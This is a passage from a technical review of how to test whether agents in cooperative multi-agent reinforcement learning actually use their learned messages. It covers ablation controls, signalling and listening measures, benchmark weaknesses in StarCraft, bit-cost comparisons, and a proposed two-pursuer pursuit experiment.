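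Another control keeps the channel but scrambles its messages throughout training. At each step, pursuer 2 receives a message that pursuer 1 sent at the same step of a different episode. The scrambled team has the same networks, KL penalty and noise as the original, but its messages have nothing to do with the current evader. If it performs as well as the original, the content of the messages didn't cause the gain. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) used a similar control, with random messages in place of real ones. Scrambled messages can distract a receiver, so the silent team is still needed as a comparison.

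A team can do well without communicating if its agents follow a convention. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices. Agents that had memory and saw their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97. Agents that observed nothing still scored between 8.9 and 9.3, because the team had settled on predictable actions. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with scripted partners, every version scored below 5. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes a related case in which large networks memorised the environment and solved the task without using the messages.

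### Changing the messages after training

Interfering with the messages of a trained team takes less computation. The crudest way is to replace them all with zeros. Lowe and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose pursuer 1 always sends the number 5, whatever it sees. Pursuer 2's network has adapted to that constant, so a sudden 0 may disrupt its decisions even though the 5 carried no information. NDQ's win rate fell after its designers cut every message, but this effect may explain some or all of the drop.

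Shuffling messages between episodes avoids the problem, since pursuer 2 still receives the kinds of message it was trained on. If pursuer 1 always sends a 5, pursuer 2 still receives a 5 after shuffling. If pursuer 1 always named the evader's side correctly and pursuer 2 always followed the message, shuffling would reduce correct moves from 100% to 50%.

That drop measures how much pursuer 2 relies on the messages, which can differ from how much they help. Suppose pursuer 2 can see the evader too but has learned to follow the messages anyway. Shuffling would still halve its correct moves, even though a team trained without a channel would make no mistakes. If shuffling changes nothing, the trained agents are probably not using the messages' content.

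A more precise intervention is to change one message from "east" to "west", keep everything else the same, and record whether pursuer 2 changes its move.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiving agent's behaviour.

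The mutual information between observations and messages measures signalling, as does speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Neither measure involves the receiver.

Listening is harder to measure, because two agents can react to the same thing. If both pursuers see the evader in the east, pursuer 1 may send "east" while pursuer 2 moves east without reading the message. A test of listening therefore has to hold pursuer 2's observation o fixed and vary the message m. Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication:

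CIC = average over o of Σ p(m) π(a|o,m) log₂ [ π(a|o,m) / p(a|o) ]

The sum runs over messages and actions. π(a|o,m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a, and p(a|o) is that probability averaged over messages. If "east" and "west" are equally common, the influence is 0.53 bits when pursuer 2 follows them nine times in ten and zero when it ignores them.

The published algorithm sets p(m) to the sender's message probabilities given its current observation. If the sender always names the correct side, one message has probability 1 and the measured influence is zero, however closely pursuer 2 follows the message. Using each message's overall frequency as p(m) avoids this. The one-step measure also misses messages that matter later, such as one giving the evader's velocity ten steps before a turn. For those, Lowe and colleagues suggest changing a sample of messages and tracking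 the agents' behaviour over several steps.

Averaging over situations can also hide the fact that an agent is listening. Suppose that when pursuer 2 receives "north", it turns left if it is facing east and right if it is facing west. If it faces each way equally often, the message and the turn look unrelated overall, even though pursuer 2 follows the message every time.

### When agents signal and nobody listens

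Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in a simple game. Two agents see a table of payoffs for each of them, exchange messages and then choose actions at the same time. The payoffs change at random every round. The trained agents' messages predicted their own actions, which looked like communication. The researchers then trained other pairs with scrambled messages, with a message layer that never learned, or with separate networks for messages and actions. These are the speaker-consistency scores, in nats:

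| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message layer | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference to the scores, so the signals hadn't developed because they were useful. Messages matched actions because both came from the same hidden layers, which had learned to separate situations by the action they called for. Even a random message layer on top of these features produced messages that matched the actions. When messages and actions had separate networks, most or all of the match disappeared.

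Changing a message had practically no effect on the other agent in 89% to almost 100% of test games, depending on the number of actions. The published influence scores cannot fall below the logarithm of the number of possible messages, which corresponds to zero mutual information. After subtracting this minimum, the average influence was 0.022 nats with two actions and 0.005 with four. The messages were also redundant, since a separate network could predict an opponent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

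These agents had partly conflicting goals, so the result doesn't show how often cooperating teams ignore their messages. The mechanism could still affect cooperating teams, though. CommNet's agents broadcast their hidden states, so their messages will usually depend on what they observe, whether or not other agents use them.

### Do the StarCraft benchmarks need messages?

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether units in the original StarCraft battles need to see anything. It trained "blind" teams, which received only the time step and each unit's identity and so could do little more than replay a fixed sequence of actions. With MAPPO, blind teams did as well as sighted ones on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m they did clearly worse but still won often. Blind teams learned a good policy with at least one of the two learning algorithms on all but four maps,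 which were 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

This weakens much of the evidence from StarCraft. BVME's two main maps were 3s5z and 8m_vs_9m. If a team can win 3s5z without seeing the enemy, it doesn't need messages about the enemy to win, although messages could still help it learn faster.

Ellis and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call meaningful partial observability. One agent must see something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent can't see or work out. SMACv2's random teams and starting positions defeat the blind policies but don't guarantee this condition. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which the first unit to spot an enemy can always see it when in range, while each teammate can see that enemy only with probability p. They also removed the game's list of permitted attacks, because it would have revealed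 which enemies were nearby.

With p = 1, teams of six nearly solved some of the battles against five enemies. With p = 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and p = 0.5 was about as hard. The difference in performance between p = 0 and p = 1 roughly indicates how much messages could help.

Later papers extended the criticism to standard SMACv2. In *AgentMixer* (2024), a team that could see the full state did about as well as teams with partial views. Even perfect messages couldn't tell agents more than the full state does, so communication may have little room to help. This evidence isn't conclusive, because extra inputs can slow learning. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) rejects the original SMAC because it doesn't require communication, and SMACv2 because its tasks are too similar. Communication researchers still use SMACv2, for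 example in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

StarCraft can still be a useful test if researchers change what the units see. NDQ clearly outperformed QMIX on maps where units have short sight, and M2I2 did so on maps chosen because they require communication.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including versions of SMAC and SMACv2, and found that memory improved returns in only 43% of them. This is a reason for caution about the benchmarks, but agents may still need to communicate in scenarios where memory doesn't help. For example, a message about the evader can help pursuer 2 even if pursuer 2 has never seen the evader and so has nothing to remember.

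They also propose a measure of private information flow, the information in agent i's history about agent j's action beyond what j already knows:

I(history of i; action of j | history of j)

Both histories include the current observation. If j's history also includes the messages it received, the exact value is zero for any agents that act separately, because i's history can't improve the prediction once we know everything j used to choose its action. To test a channel with this measure, researchers should leave the messages out of j's history. The measure then shows how much of the sender's private information affects the receiver's action.

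### Comparing protocols at equal cost

Once messages have proved useful, different protocols should be compared at equal numbers of bits, not equal message widths. The bit count should include every round of messages, any packet headers, and any observations that agents send to a central module to build a graph.

*Learning-based physical layer communications for multi-agent collaboration* (Mostaani, Simeone and colleagues, 2018) compared a conventional code with a learned protocol. Two agents on a 4 × 4 grid had to reach a goal at the same moment, communicating over a channel that flipped some of their bits. The conventional agents sent their position in 4 bits and added 3 bits for error correction. The learned protocol also had 7 bits, but training determined how to use them. The conventional code did well when the channel flipped 5% of the bits. At higher error rates, the learned protocol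 did better after enough training. It gave some positions the same message and used more distinct messages where confusing two positions would matter more.

Comparing protocols at a single bit budget isn't enough, because their ranking can change with the budget. Suppose a team using protocol A catches the evader in 60% of episodes at 2 bits per step and 70% at 16 bits, while a team using protocol B catches it in 40% and 90%. The curve of catch rate against bits should also include a team that sends zero bits. If that team catches the evader in 58% of episodes, A's 2-bit messages add only two percentage points.

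Repeated training runs matter as much as the budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, team size, implementation detail or random seed. Tessera and colleagues compare methods in pairs of runs with the same seed and use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. With three pairs, the one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.125, so even three wins can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Five pairs can reach it only if all five favour the same method. With ten pairs, the result can still be significant even if the four smallest differences favour the other method.

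### Estimating information from samples

Researchers can easily count the bits sent, but they have to estimate how much information a message carries. For small alphabets, they can use a table to do this. Mostaani and colleagues found that when agents on a 4 × 4 grid had 6 bits and no noise, the learned messages carried almost 30% less information about position than the conventional ones.

Tables of counts can't reliably estimate the mutual information between observations and messages when the messages are long and made of real numbers. If 1,000 samples contain 1,000 different observations and 1,000 different messages, each message seems to identify its observation perfectly, so the table gives an estimate of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the messages are random noise.

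Other estimators compare the distances between nearby samples. These distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because even the nearest samples are then far apart. Among 1,000 random points in a square, a point's nearest neighbour is about 3% as far away as an average point. In 50 dimensions, it is roughly 70% as far away.

A simple check is to shuffle the messages among the observations and estimate the mutual information again. Shuffling makes the true value zero, so a result of 8 bits would show that the estimator is unreliable at this sample size. It is also safer to estimate how much a message reveals about a variable with few possible values, such as the evader's quadrant, than about a whole observation.

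### Three efficiency indices and how to game them

Two papers by the same group, from November 2025 and June 2026, try to combine success and communication cost in one number. In Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, S is the success rate and the three indices are:

| Index | Formula | Better | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
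| Information entropy (IEI) | average message entropy / S | lower | put all the content into one number |
| Specialisation (SEI) | average similarity between agents' messages / S | lower | give each agent a different constant message |
| Topology (TEI) | S / number of messages | higher | send fewer but much longer messages |

The entropy in the IEI is not the entropy of the message distribution. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, explain in a footnote that they divide the absolute value of each number in a message by the total and treat the results as probabilities:

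pₖ = |mₖ| / Σ|m|, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

H measures how evenly a message's magnitude is spread across its entries. If pursuer 1 sends (1, 0, 0, 0) for east and (−1, 0, 0, 0) for west, H is zero even though the message carries one bit of information. H is 2 bits if the pursuer always sends (1, 1, 1, 1), which carries no information.

The SEI uses cosine similarity, which can be negative, so a less successful team can get a better score. Lower scores are better, but at an average similarity of −0.2, a team that always succeeds scores −0.2 and one that succeeds half the time scores −0.4. The index also penalises two pursuers for independently confirming the same sighting. The TEI ignores message length and has no finite value for a team that succeeds without sending any messages.

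Both papers add their indices to the training loss and test five methods at a simulated road junction with five cars. The 2026 paper uses only the IEI. Multiplying its reported index by the success rate recovers the approximate entropy:

| Method | Success before and after | IEI before and after | Implied entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 74%, 90% | 7.5, 5.5 | 5.6, 5.0 |
| GA-Comm | 94%, 94% | 5.2, 5.2 | 4.9, 4.9 |
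| TarMAC | 76%, 96% | 7.7, 6.9 | 5.9, 6.6 |
| MAGIC | 89%, 100% | 6.7, 5.6 | 6.0, 5.6 |
| IC3Net | 85%, 98% | 5.7, 5.2 | 4.8, 5.1 |

For TarMAC and IC3Net, the index improved while the entropy rose, so the improvement came entirely from more successful crossings. The extra loss term may help training, but these results don't show that it generally made messages more compact. Zhang and colleagues used three seeds and reported the best performance during training, which favours methods with unstable results. Neither paper compares its teams with one that sends no messages.

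A return-against-bits curve avoids most of these problems because it keeps success and cost separate.

### A minimal test for two pursuers

The test should use a game in which the team needs messages to do well. In a pursuit game with two pursuers, pursuer 1 sees the evader, which starts in a random quadrant and follows a fixed rule with some randomness. Pursuer 2 can't see the evader. It also can't see pursuer 1, whose movements could reveal the evader's direction. A capture requires both pursuers.

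The experiment trains four kinds of team, with the same network size, tuning effort and ten seeds:

1. Pursuer 1 sends one of four symbols at each step, which costs 2 bits.
2. The team has no messages.
3. The team trains and plays with scrambled messages.
4. Pursuer 2 sees the evader directly and receives no messages.

All teams then face the same evaders from the same starting positions. After training, the researchers also shuffle the first team's messages and swap individual symbols to see whether pursuer 2 changes direction. With four quadrants and four symbols, a table of 16 cells is enough to measure signalling.

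| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Team 4 does no better than team 2 | the game doesn't need messages |
| Team 1 beats team 2 but not team 3 | the gain comes from the network or its training |
| Team 1 only matches team 2, but shuffling hurts it | the agents rely on messages they could do without |
| Team 1 beats teams 2 and 3, and shuffling hurts it | the content of the messages helps |
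| The symbols match the quadrants, but swapping them changes nothing | pursuer 1 signals and pursuer 2 doesn't listen |

Repeating the first team with alphabets of two and sixteen symbols would add points at 1 and 4 bits to the curve. The silent team provides the point at zero bits. The drones that did well while ignoring their teammates show that this point can be high.

### One protocol for several tasks

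A protocol that helps in one game may be useless in another. Zhu and colleagues' Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS) trains a single protocol on several related tasks at once. Each agent describes what it sees as a list of entities, such as teammates and enemies, with the same features for each. A shared encoder turns a list of any length into a message of fixed width, so it works for different team sizes.

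MCS also trains a network to predict the senders' actions from their messages. This directly rewards a link between messages and the sender's actions, which Lowe and colleagues found even when receivers ignored the messages. A strong link would therefore be poor evidence that MCS's agents communicate.

The researchers compared MCS with DT2GS, a multi-task method without messages. The two did about equally well on four StarCraft maps with marines. MCS did better on three maps with stalkers and zealots, in two football tasks, and in a grid game where one agent must stand on a button while another collects a diamond. Messages seem more likely to help in the grid game than on the stalker and zealot maps, because blind teams matched sighted ones on two of those maps, 2s3z and 3s5z.

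DT2GS has no communication channel, but it also differs from MCS in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of messages. The main ablations remove the prediction network and the mask that blocks unimportant messages, but not the channel. Blocking too many messages tended to lower the win rate, which suggests that some of them were useful. Comparing MCS with a version that has no channel would be a clearer test.

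The results show that one network can learn to communicate in several tasks at once, but not that the protocol transfers to a new task, because MCS trained on every task in the comparison. To test transfer, researchers could freeze the message encoder and train only the receivers on an unfamiliar task, such as pursuit with an extra evader. If the protocol transfers, the team should outperform both a silent team and a team whose frozen encoder has random weights. The comparison with random weights matters because receivers can learn to use information even in messages from an untrained encoder.
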